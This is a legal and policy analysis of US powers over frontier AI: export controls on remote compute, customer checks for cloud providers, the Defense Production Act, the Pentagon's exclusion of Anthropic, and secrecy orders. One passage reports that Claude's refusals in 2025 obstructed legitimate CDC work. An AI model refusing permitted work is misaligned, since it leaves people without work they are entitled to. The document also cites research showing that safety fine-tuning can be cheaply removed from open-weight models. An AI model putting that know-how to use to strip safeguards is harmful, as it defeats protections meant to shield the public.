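Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* points out that ECRA gives BIS power over the export, re-export and in-country transfer of commodities, software and technology. Computing power does not clearly fit any of these categories. In January 2009 BIS advised that renting it out was a service outside the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. This was one of the advisory opinions that later made the June 2026 letter to Anthropic hard to defend. BIS could reply, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* notes, that it never meant these opinions to settle every case.

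The November rule has a firmer legal basis than the letter because BIS applied the licence requirement to the hardware. A chip is a commodity, and sending one to Malaysia is an export. The EAR already make some licences depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* describes rules that require a licence if the exporter knows that an item will help to make missiles or chemical weapons. For new shipments, BIS has extended this approach to another use.

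Chips already abroad are harder to cover. BIS relies on the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. On this view, a data centre that replaces a Malaysian tenant with a Chinese one has transferred its chips, even though nobody has moved them. The operator could argue that nothing has changed, because it is still renting out computing power.

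BIS's argument is weakest where a data centre already had Chinese customers before the rule. Neither the end use nor the end user has changed, yet the operator must get a licence to continue. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not specify which prohibition the operator would otherwise break. It may comply anyway, because BIS can restrict the operator's future supply of chips.

A challenger would also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let Commerce require a licence when a foreign company uses a controlled item over a network. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Gear Live, but the Senate has not. BIS had urged Congress to pass it, and its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told the House that existing controls did not cover remote access.

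As with the letter to Anthropic, the bill suggests but does not prove that BIS lacked the power. The opinions of a later House are weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and an agency may ask for a law to remove doubt about a power it already has. A challenger would also face the narrow judicial review that applies to all export controls, and the companies with the most reason to sue depend on BIS for licences.

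Congress may soon make the dispute less important. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The act includes provisions to keep Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips in foreign data centres. The defence bill had not yet passed.

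The Remote Access Security Act might cover access to AI models as well as chips. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* quotes a definition of cloud services that includes services for training or operating an AI model, and suggests that Commerce might use it to control access to American models. That power would have given the letter to Anthropic the legal basis it lacked, though still only for foreign users.

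### Foreign customers of American data centres

The November rule does not apply to chips in American data centres, because they have not left the country and an in-country transfer under the EAR has to take place in a foreign country. A Chinese company that needs a licence to use 800 H100s in Malaysia may therefore be able to rent them in the United States without one. LawAI explains that Americans still need a licence for any service that they know may help certain countries' military intelligence, or the development of weapons of mass destruction anywhere. But a cloud company often doesn't know what its customers are doing.

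In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and the people who own them, and to make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. Providers would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer might be training a large model that could assist in cyberattacks. Commerce could have restricted or banned accounts held by particular foreigners or from particular countries.

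The proposal was based on two executive orders. Trump signed the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously, and Biden's order of October 2023 added the report on AI training. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept his own, so only the identity checks are still backed by an executive order. The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized either requirement.

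In June 2026 two members of Congress proposed a much milder measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Providers probably have no general duty to report now, since such a duty would make the bill largely unnecessary.

Because the 2024 proposal rested on IEEPA, its main duties covered only foreign customers. A provider would have had to ask every customer enough to tell whether they were foreign, but it would have had no further duties for customers it knew were American.

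### How a duty to check American customers could work

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose adapting banks' customer checks for cloud providers. The government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to spare ordinary customers and adjust it as the technology changed. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report those who were high-risk. Egan and Heim see an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's computing power and cut the customer off at any time.

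A provider could apply such a threshold without reading customers' code, because the number of chips a customer rents, multiplied by the rental hours and the chips' top speed, gives the maximum number of operations the customer can have performed. An H100 at its theoretical 16-bit peak would take about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, or half that with 8-bit numbers. At an assumed $2 an hour, a training run of that size on rented H100s would therefore cost at least about $28 million, even with 8-bit numbers. A check at this level would affect very few customers, whereas one at the November rule's threshold would affect many start-ups and universities.

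The maximum doesn't show what the customer is doing, since a company may rent as many chips to run a popular chatbot as to train a new model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could often tell the difference from technical data they already collect, such as how heavily the chips are used and how they communicate. A provider could also ask customers what they are doing, and make a false answer grounds for closing the account.

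Customers might also divide a training run among several providers, so that each one sees only part of it. Bank customers similarly split cash deposits to stay below the reporting limit, which is a federal crime. A reporting scheme for computing power would need a similar prohibition and an agency that could add up the reports from different providers.

Congress would almost certainly have to authorise all this. The nearest existing power is section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the President collect information from industry for national defence. Biden's 2023 order used it to require reports on large training runs. LawAI notes that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off industry surveys, so a permanent reporting duty was unusual. It also concludes that a full system for tracking frontier AI would need new legislation.

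A state could act without waiting for Congress. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required operators of large computing clusters to record the identity, means of payment and business purpose of any customer using enough computing to train a covered model. It would also have required them to be able to shut down that customer's computing. Such a law might push customers towards data centres in other states. If it covered those data centres too, their operators could argue that California was regulating commerce beyond its borders.

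The First Amendment is probably less of an obstacle here than for a law about model outputs, because the duty falls on a company selling a service and doesn't depend on what anybody says. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), however, the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities disclose their major donors, because the state collected far more names than it needed. A political group that trained its own model could raise a similar complaint, but it would be harder to sustain against a threshold that affects only a few very large customers.

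### Bank records and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the government often needs a warrant to obtain private information. American cloud customers could object that a reporting law lets officials watch them without a warrant. Customers of foreign data centres would have a weaker objection, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that the amendment did not protect a foreigner's property abroad.

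Banks made much the same objection to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires them to keep records of their customers and report large cash transactions. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). It held that keeping records was not a search, because officials still needed legal process to see them. It also held that the reporting duty did not violate the banks' own rights, partly because they were parties to the transactions. The Court left open whether the reports violated depositors' rights, because no depositor who sued had claimed to make transactions large enough to report.

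Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court held that depositors have no protected expectation of privacy in their bank's records. If courts treat cloud accounts like bank accounts, a law could require a provider to report a customer's name, owners, payments and total hours of computing.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limits that reasoning. Police had obtained months of phone-company records showing where a man's phone had been. The Court ruled that they needed a warrant even though private companies held the records, because such records give a detailed history of a person's movements and people can hardly avoid creating them. It left *Miller* in place and called its decision narrow.

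A monthly total of chip-hours is much more like a bank record than a history of someone's movements. It usually describes a company, and renting 30,000 chips is not an unavoidable part of daily life. The customer's code, training data and weights are more sensitive because they could reveal trade secrets and private information about the people in the data. Courts have treated the contents of stored emails as private even though a provider holds them, and they might well treat the contents of a rented server the same way. A law that required only names and totals would therefore be much safer legally than one that let officials inspect the training.

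A law on cloud records would also need to let providers object to further inquiries before a neutral decision-maker. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. The city could require hotels to keep registers, but it had to give them that chance to object. Even with this protection, the law's defenders could not rely entirely on *Shultz*. Justice Powell, one of the six justices who voted to uphold the Bank Secrecy Act, warned that significantly extending the Act's reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions.

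### Developers that own their chips

Customer checks by cloud providers could reveal a start-up's undisclosed training run, but they would do little about companies that train on their own equipment. Google, for example, designs its own chips and trains its models in its own data centres, so no outside provider could report its training runs.

A duty on sellers of chips would close part of this gap. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests a registry of who owns advanced chips. Only a few companies make such chips, so the government could start with a short list of sellers. For a company like Google, which makes chips for itself, the duty would have to apply to internal use as well as sales.

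The November rule's monthly reports create something like this registry for American companies in five foreign countries. Those companies do not have to file a monthly report with BIS when they buy chips for a data centre in Texas. Malaysia also plans a registry. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

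The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders have also agreed to attach to the defence bill, would not change that. Eastland says it would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible, but Nvidia has since said it will require smaller foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use software that can locate its processors.

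*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) examines one way to check a chip's location, which is to measure how quickly it responds to a signal from a server whose position is known. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. Such a test could show that a chip registered in Malaysia isn't in Beijing, but not who was renting it or what they were training.

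*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes checks on the chips themselves. Each chip would occasionally save a record derived from the weights it was processing. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the saved records matched a training run it had declared. The checks would cover companies that own their chips, but would require changes to the chips' software and perhaps their hardware. They would also be much more intrusive than a bank's report of a cash deposit, so *Shultz* would offer them less support.

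Even a complete record of training runs would not give officials the power to stop one. Congress or a state legislature would have to grant that power, and doing so would revive the free-speech dispute over licensing.

### Models that anyone can download

Checks on large purchases of computing are of little use once a developer has published the weights, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Compressed to four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 trillion bytes, which fit in the memory of 18 H100s. Running the model takes some extra memory, so three standard eight-chip servers would probably be enough. A data centre could rent out more than thirty of these three-server sets before it reached the November rule's threshold.

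Removing a model's safeguards costs even less. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used a single chip and less than $200 to train away most of the refusals of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. A threshold low enough to catch this would cover almost everyone who rents a chip. Identity records could still help the police trace a criminal who used a rented server, but someone running a smaller model on a home computer would leave no such record.

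The November rule may do more about future open-weight models. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they are not allowed to import. If laboratories like these lose access to large foreign data centres, their next models may be weaker or arrive later. The rule would then delay an open release without requiring anyone to get permission to publish, which avoids the First Amendment problem. It would not affect American developers this way, because they can train on any number of chips at home and publish the results.

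## Compelling or excluding a domestic developer: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Congress wrote the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) to let the President direct American industry for national defence, so unlike export controls and emergency sanctions, it does not depend on a foreign party or a border crossing. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic, then excluded the company from defence work under other laws. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift restrictions on its model, whereas a safety regulator would usually want to add them. But the two court rulings in the dispute are the best evidence so far of how judges treat a security order against an American AI developer.

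### Two usage limits and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or switch off a model it had delivered.

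In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He said he might instead invoke the DPA to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

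The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he made the designation formal under two statutes. He did not carry out the threat to use the DPA.

### What Title I can order

Three of the DPA's original seven titles remain in use. Title I contains the main powers to compel companies. Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production, but not compel them to. Title VII lets the government gather information.

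Under Title I, the President can require a company to accept a defence contract that it is able to perform, and to perform it before its other contracts. A manufacturer that receives a priority order for army engines must build them first, even if its commercial customers have to wait. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

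The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* reprints part of an analysis by Rozenshtein, who separates two demands that Hegseth might have made. One was for the existing Claude without the contractual limits. Rozenshtein considers the law on this contested, because the government could describe the demand as an order for a product it already used, while Anthropic could describe it as an order for a product it had never sold. BIS's regulations on priority orders help Anthropic a little, since they let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale. The government could reply that this phrase covers terms such as price and delivery, and does not let a supplier choose which military operations its product serves.

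The more extreme demand would have been for Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic's position against that demand is much stronger, because the same regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic would first have to build a version of Claude that performs the tasks Claude refuses.

A priority order under Title I cannot directly forbid a release, because it only determines which customer the company must serve first. Once the developer has served the government, it may sell to everyone else.

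The allocation power looks more promising because it can block a sale. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to bar exports of certain masks and gloves unless the agency approved them. Before the President uses Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, however, he must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market. Masks were scarce, but a bank that uses a hosted model does not deprive the Army of it. An official who wanted to keep a dangerous model off the market would therefore have to argue that the military needed it too badly to share, which would not be the real reason for the order. The major questions doctrine would make that argument even harder.

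A draft amendment from June 2026, on file with the House Rules Committee (2026), would narrow the power further by limiting such control of the civilian market to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days if the President reported to Congress that defence required it.

Computing power fits the allocation provision better than models do, because chips and data-centre capacity can run short. The President could direct them to defence work first, which might delay a company's next training run. If he did so only to cause that delay, the order would again rest on a shortage that did not exist.

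Title I could still improve safety modestly. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agency could place a priority order for early access to a new model, or for the developer's help in testing whether the model can break into the control systems of power stations. A developer that already gives officials such access voluntarily would find it hard to claim that it does not supply the service. Even if the results were alarming, Title I would not let the agency stop the launch.

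### What Title VII can find out

Section 705, in Title VII, lets the President require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony. Section 4.2 of President Biden's October 2023 executive order relied on it. Companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report their training activities, their measures to protect the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

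BIS ran a pilot survey in 2024 and in September proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule. While the requirement lasted, it covered much of what the state laws miss. The government asked for specific information about models still in training, regardless of who the customers were or whether the developer planned to publish the weights.

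The President can use section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) only to obtain information that helps him administer the Act, which includes studying whether American industry can support national defence. He can easily request information about a model's skill at cyberattacks on that basis, but a request about its usefulness for consumer fraud would be much harder to justify.

The government can most easily demand test results that already exist. Ordering a company to run new tests is harder to justify, because section 705 gives a right to obtain information and does not mention making a company run tests to produce it. The 2023 order called for the results of testing based on government guidance, which left some doubt about what a company that had run no such tests would have to report. Officials might argue instead that the power to inspect property lets them test the model themselves,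 but this would be a new use of a power written with books and factories in mind.

A developer could object that a demand for test results is compelled speech. The objection would be fairly weak against a demand for scores, logs and other existing records, which resembles an ordinary subpoena. The company would be disclosing facts to the government, not the public, because section 705 protects information that a company asks the government to keep confidential. If officials also required the company to estimate the chance that its model would cause a catastrophe, its lawyers could cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* to argue that this was a compelled opinion. Officials could avoid most of the compelled-speech problem by collecting the records and making the estimate themselves.

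### Whether the Act is still in force

Congress has always given the DPA an expiry date. It let the Act lapse on 30 September 2025 and revived it in November. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, most of the powers were then due to end on 30 September 2026, and a House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend them by five years.

It is unclear whether the DPA's Title I powers survived that date. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* describes a stopgap funding law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, which was signed on 2 September and funds the government until 11 December. The "extensions" in its title may include one for the DPA. If they do not, and no other law extended the DPA, the Title I powers have lapsed again.

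During a lapse in the Defense Production Act, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts or add a priority rating to an existing contract, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains. They can arguably still place orders under contracts that are already rated. The President would have little other authority to rely on. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

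The reporting power may last longer. Section 705 states that the President may use it while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. A company could dispute this, because the expiry clause also covers most of Title VII.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that a few sections of the Act have no expiry date. One of them, section 708, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. This could help developers that wanted to agree on safety tests or to slow down together, but an agreement would not bind a developer that stayed out.

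### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

The two designations of 3 March rest on laws that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain systems without the usual procedures for barring a contractor. Anthropic had to sue twice because, as Lawfare explains, challenges under one of the laws must go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Small differences in wording between the laws' definitions turned out to matter.

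| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: upheld, 2–1 |

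In California, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had instead openly refused a contract term. The Pentagon argued in a four-page risk memorandum that the company wanted an "operational veto" and might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not do this, and the government then argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. The government conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its remaining reason was that it did not trust Anthropic.

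Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained only a bare statement that none was available. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the assessment, was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. On 4 March, a day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

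The court entered final judgment for Anthropic and vacated the designation under section 3252, according to *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). Lin did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and accepted that it could choose another supplier by lawful means.

### How free speech came back as a retaliation claim

The speech at issue was Amodei's, in essays, interviews and public statements about how the military should use AI, so Lin did not have to decide whether Claude's answers are speech. A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

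The officials themselves had supplied much of the evidence. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The Pentagon wrote in its memorandum that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The threat to invoke the DPA also weakened the government's case, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security only days before Hegseth called the company a danger.

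The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the two limits had been in the contract for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and granted Anthropic a security clearance. She found no discussion of distrust from before the dispute became public.

Courts give the government more leeway to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer, weighing its interests against the speaker's under *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). Lin thought that test did not apply, because a ban on private companies' dealings with Anthropic went far beyond ending a contract. She added that the government would lose under that test too. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, and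 he would not give a yes or no answer.

Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) was published by the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supports the Pentagon's position. Thayer agrees that invoking national security should not end judicial review, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a real practical problem for the Pentagon and a reason to buy from another supplier, but it does not explain why a company that sells boots to the Army should have to stop using Claude for its accounting.

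### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate"

The D.C. Circuit considered only the designation under section 4713. National Law Review (2026) explains that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude's design and operation when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. Anthropic argued that the neighbouring words "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that the law is about bad motives. The majority answered that "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent, and that the definition uses the word twice, once for what somebody does to a product and once for the effect on how it works.

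The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but they thought the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion about section 3252, whose reference to an adversary more clearly requires hostility. The two courts therefore do not conflict on what the statutes mean.

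Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, relying on the principle that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it. She argued that "otherwise manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. On the majority's reading, the government could designate as a supply chain risk any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay. Such a company might also count as a risk because it could deny the government access.

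The majority's reading also strains the facts in one respect. The two limits that started the dispute were contract terms, which Anthropic could not enforce through the model. Claude is trained to refuse some requests, and in 2025 those refusals obstructed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using a commercial version, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. To connect the contract dispute to the statute, the majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might later train its limits into the model. That is possible, though the Pentagon tests each new version before deploying it.

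On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to reject the petition, arguing that it raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Unless a court reverses the ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling does not let the Pentagon bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

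### How far the judges deferred

The courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted, though both inferred its motive from what it had previously tolerated. Lin reasoned that the public criticism must have provoked officials, because they had accepted the contractual limits for two years. The D.C. majority reasoned that the cause must have been Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses", since officials had tolerated the company's public advocacy for years.

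Both inferences are questionable because two things changed at about the same time. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use, which explains why the old limits became unacceptable. The dispute also reached the newspapers in January and February. The contract dispute plausibly explains the exclusion from defence systems, though the Pentagon's own memorandum makes it hard to believe that the press coverage played no part. It doesn't explain the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic nearly as well. The government admitted that no statute authorised that ban, which would have done nothing to secure a military network. Lin was reviewing both that ban and Trump's order to every agency, so she was judging a more punitive set of measures than the D.C. Circuit was.

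The two courts also treated the Pentagon's predictions differently. Lin accepted that officials deserve deference on national security but still required some articulable reason to suspect sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit required less. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's choice of AI during a war. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas stressed that the model was unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks apply to every large language model, so they would support excluding any developer the Pentagon distrusted.

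The disagreement over procedure matters for any emergency safety order. Lin held that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to reply before the designation, since nothing was urgent and a reply would have corrected the mistake about remote access. The D.C. Circuit thought a chance to object afterwards was enough, given the government's need to act quickly. A regulator who finds that a model is helping somebody attack a hospital could probably act before giving notice even under Lin's approach, because she accepted that real urgency can justify doing so.

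Retaliation claims could also limit the other instruments. Courts can still hear constitutional claims against export controls, so a developer that criticised the government and soon afterwards received a letter like the one sent to Anthropic in June could argue that the letter was retaliation. That claim would be much harder to make, and easier to disprove, if officials had published a technical threshold in advance and applied it to every developer, rather than using a secret standard or writing to a single company.

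### Powers that can remove safeguards

Exclusion gives the government only limited influence over what a developer sells to the public. Anthropic told the California court that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but much of that loss depended on the ban on contractors' private dealings. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A developer with a dangerous model and few defence customers could accept the designation and keep selling the model.

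Where exclusion does have force, it may work against safety. Most frontier developers train their models to refuse certain tasks, and on the D.C. Circuit's reading, this is the kind of manipulation that can make a developer a supply chain risk. The definition does not depend on whether the developer's changes make the model safer, so a future defence secretary could use the same reading against a developer whose model had too few safeguards. An official could likewise use Title I for or against safety, by ordering a test of a model's dangers or trying to order a version with fewer limits.

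The free-speech argument against safety laws could also protect developers from orders to remove safeguards. If a developer's choices about refusals are its own expression, both legislatures and the Pentagon will find it hard to dictate them. If Salib is right that a model's output is nobody's speech, the state has more freedom to require safeguards, and a developer ordered to remove them would have to rely mainly on the limits in the statute. The argument would do less to protect contract terms like Anthropic's, because restricting what a customer may do with a product looks more like ordinary commerce than expression.

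With an open-weight model, the Pentagon would not need to compel anyone, because it could download the weights, run them on its own computers and cheaply train away the refusals. The developer's licence might forbid some military uses, but the developer could not see whether the Pentagon was complying. Officials could still use section 705 to learn what a model can do before it is published, but they could not use Title I or a supply chain designation to recall it afterwards.

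## Government secrecy orders: the hydrogen-bomb article case of 1979

The Pentagon's powers could drive customers away from Anthropic, but they could not keep a model off the market. Two older laws let the government forbid private Americans from disclosing technical information they worked out themselves. The Atomic Energy Act covers information about nuclear weapons, and the Invention Secrecy Act covers inventions described in patent applications. If either law applied to AI, or if Congress passed a similar law for AI, officials could block the publication of model weights or a research paper.

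### The article and the injunction

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the federal trial court in Wisconsin ordered the magazine *The Progressive* not to publish the technical parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine had sent the draft to the Energy Department on 27 February and asked it to check the technical accuracy. The department replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

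The government relied on a category in the Atomic Energy Act called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on making nuclear material or producing energy from it, unless the government has declassified the data. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever creates it, so lawyers call it "born secret". Ordinary classification, which rests on a presidential order, applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Act forbids anyone from disclosing Restricted Data with "reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. It also lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance.

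*The Progressive* argued that any diligent reader could find the information in public sources. The government answered that the article contained some ideas nobody had published, and that combining scattered public facts could itself be dangerous. Warren agreed with the government. On 26 March he offered both sides mediation by a panel that would include weapons scientists and journalists. They did not settle, and he issued a preliminary injunction, which would have lasted until a trial. He knew of no earlier case in which an American court had restrained a publication in this way.

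### How the judge distinguished the Pentagon Papers

In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. In an opinion that one other justice joined, Justice Stewart would have let the government block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

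Warren gave three reasons why his case differed from the Pentagon Papers case. The Pentagon Papers described events at least three years old. The government had shown little danger from publishing them beyond embarrassment. Most importantly, a federal statute specifically prohibited disclosing nuclear-weapon data, but no such statute covered the Pentagon Papers. Warren added that the danger of publishing the article would have justified an injunction even without the statute.

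Warren found that the article met Stewart's test, but his own findings make that doubtful. He accepted that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists. The danger was that the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. That harm is serious but hard to call immediate, and Warren mostly wrote that it *could* happen.

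His decision seems to have depended more on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas nobody could undo a nuclear war that resulted from wrongly allowing it. This reasoning would help a government that wanted to hold back a dangerous AI model, since nobody can recall published weights either. It would also justify restraining almost anything with a possible link to a large enough catastrophe, however unlikely, which Stewart's word "surely" seems meant to prevent.

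No higher court decided whether Warren was right. The government dropped the case after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing similar information. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). *The Progressive* printed its article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. Other courts need not follow Warren's ruling, but Mark and Scher note that it is the only one to directly address how the First Amendment applies to born-secret research.

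### Secrecy orders on patent applications

The government uses the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 every year, though the Act is much less famous than the *Progressive* case. A patent application has to describe an invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make it, so publishing the application could help an enemy. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the Patent Office shows defence agencies applications that might be harmful to publish. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. In peacetime the order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely.

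According to Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, a secrecy order binds everyone who knows of the invention, and anyone who breaks it risks a fine, prison and loss of the patent. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, though a 1980 congressional report called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". The list of topics that trigger a review is classified, and the most recent readable version, from 1971, includes inflatable boats.

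According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 orders were in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Agencies imposed 674 new orders in the five years to then, only 76 of them on private inventors. Nestor argues that those orders may be unconstitutional prior restraints. They rarely reach a court, partly because an inventor may lose the right to bring a free-speech claim once the agency lifts the order. Legion's lawsuit over Fable 5 ended without a ruling for a similar reason.

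An AI developer can avoid a patent secrecy order by keeping its weights and training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for a patent, because the Patent Office can send the defence agencies only the applications it receives. The developer can also publish before applying, since patent law often lets an inventor disclose an invention and still apply within a year. Nestor thinks a 2013 reform that widened this allowance has made secrecy orders less effective.

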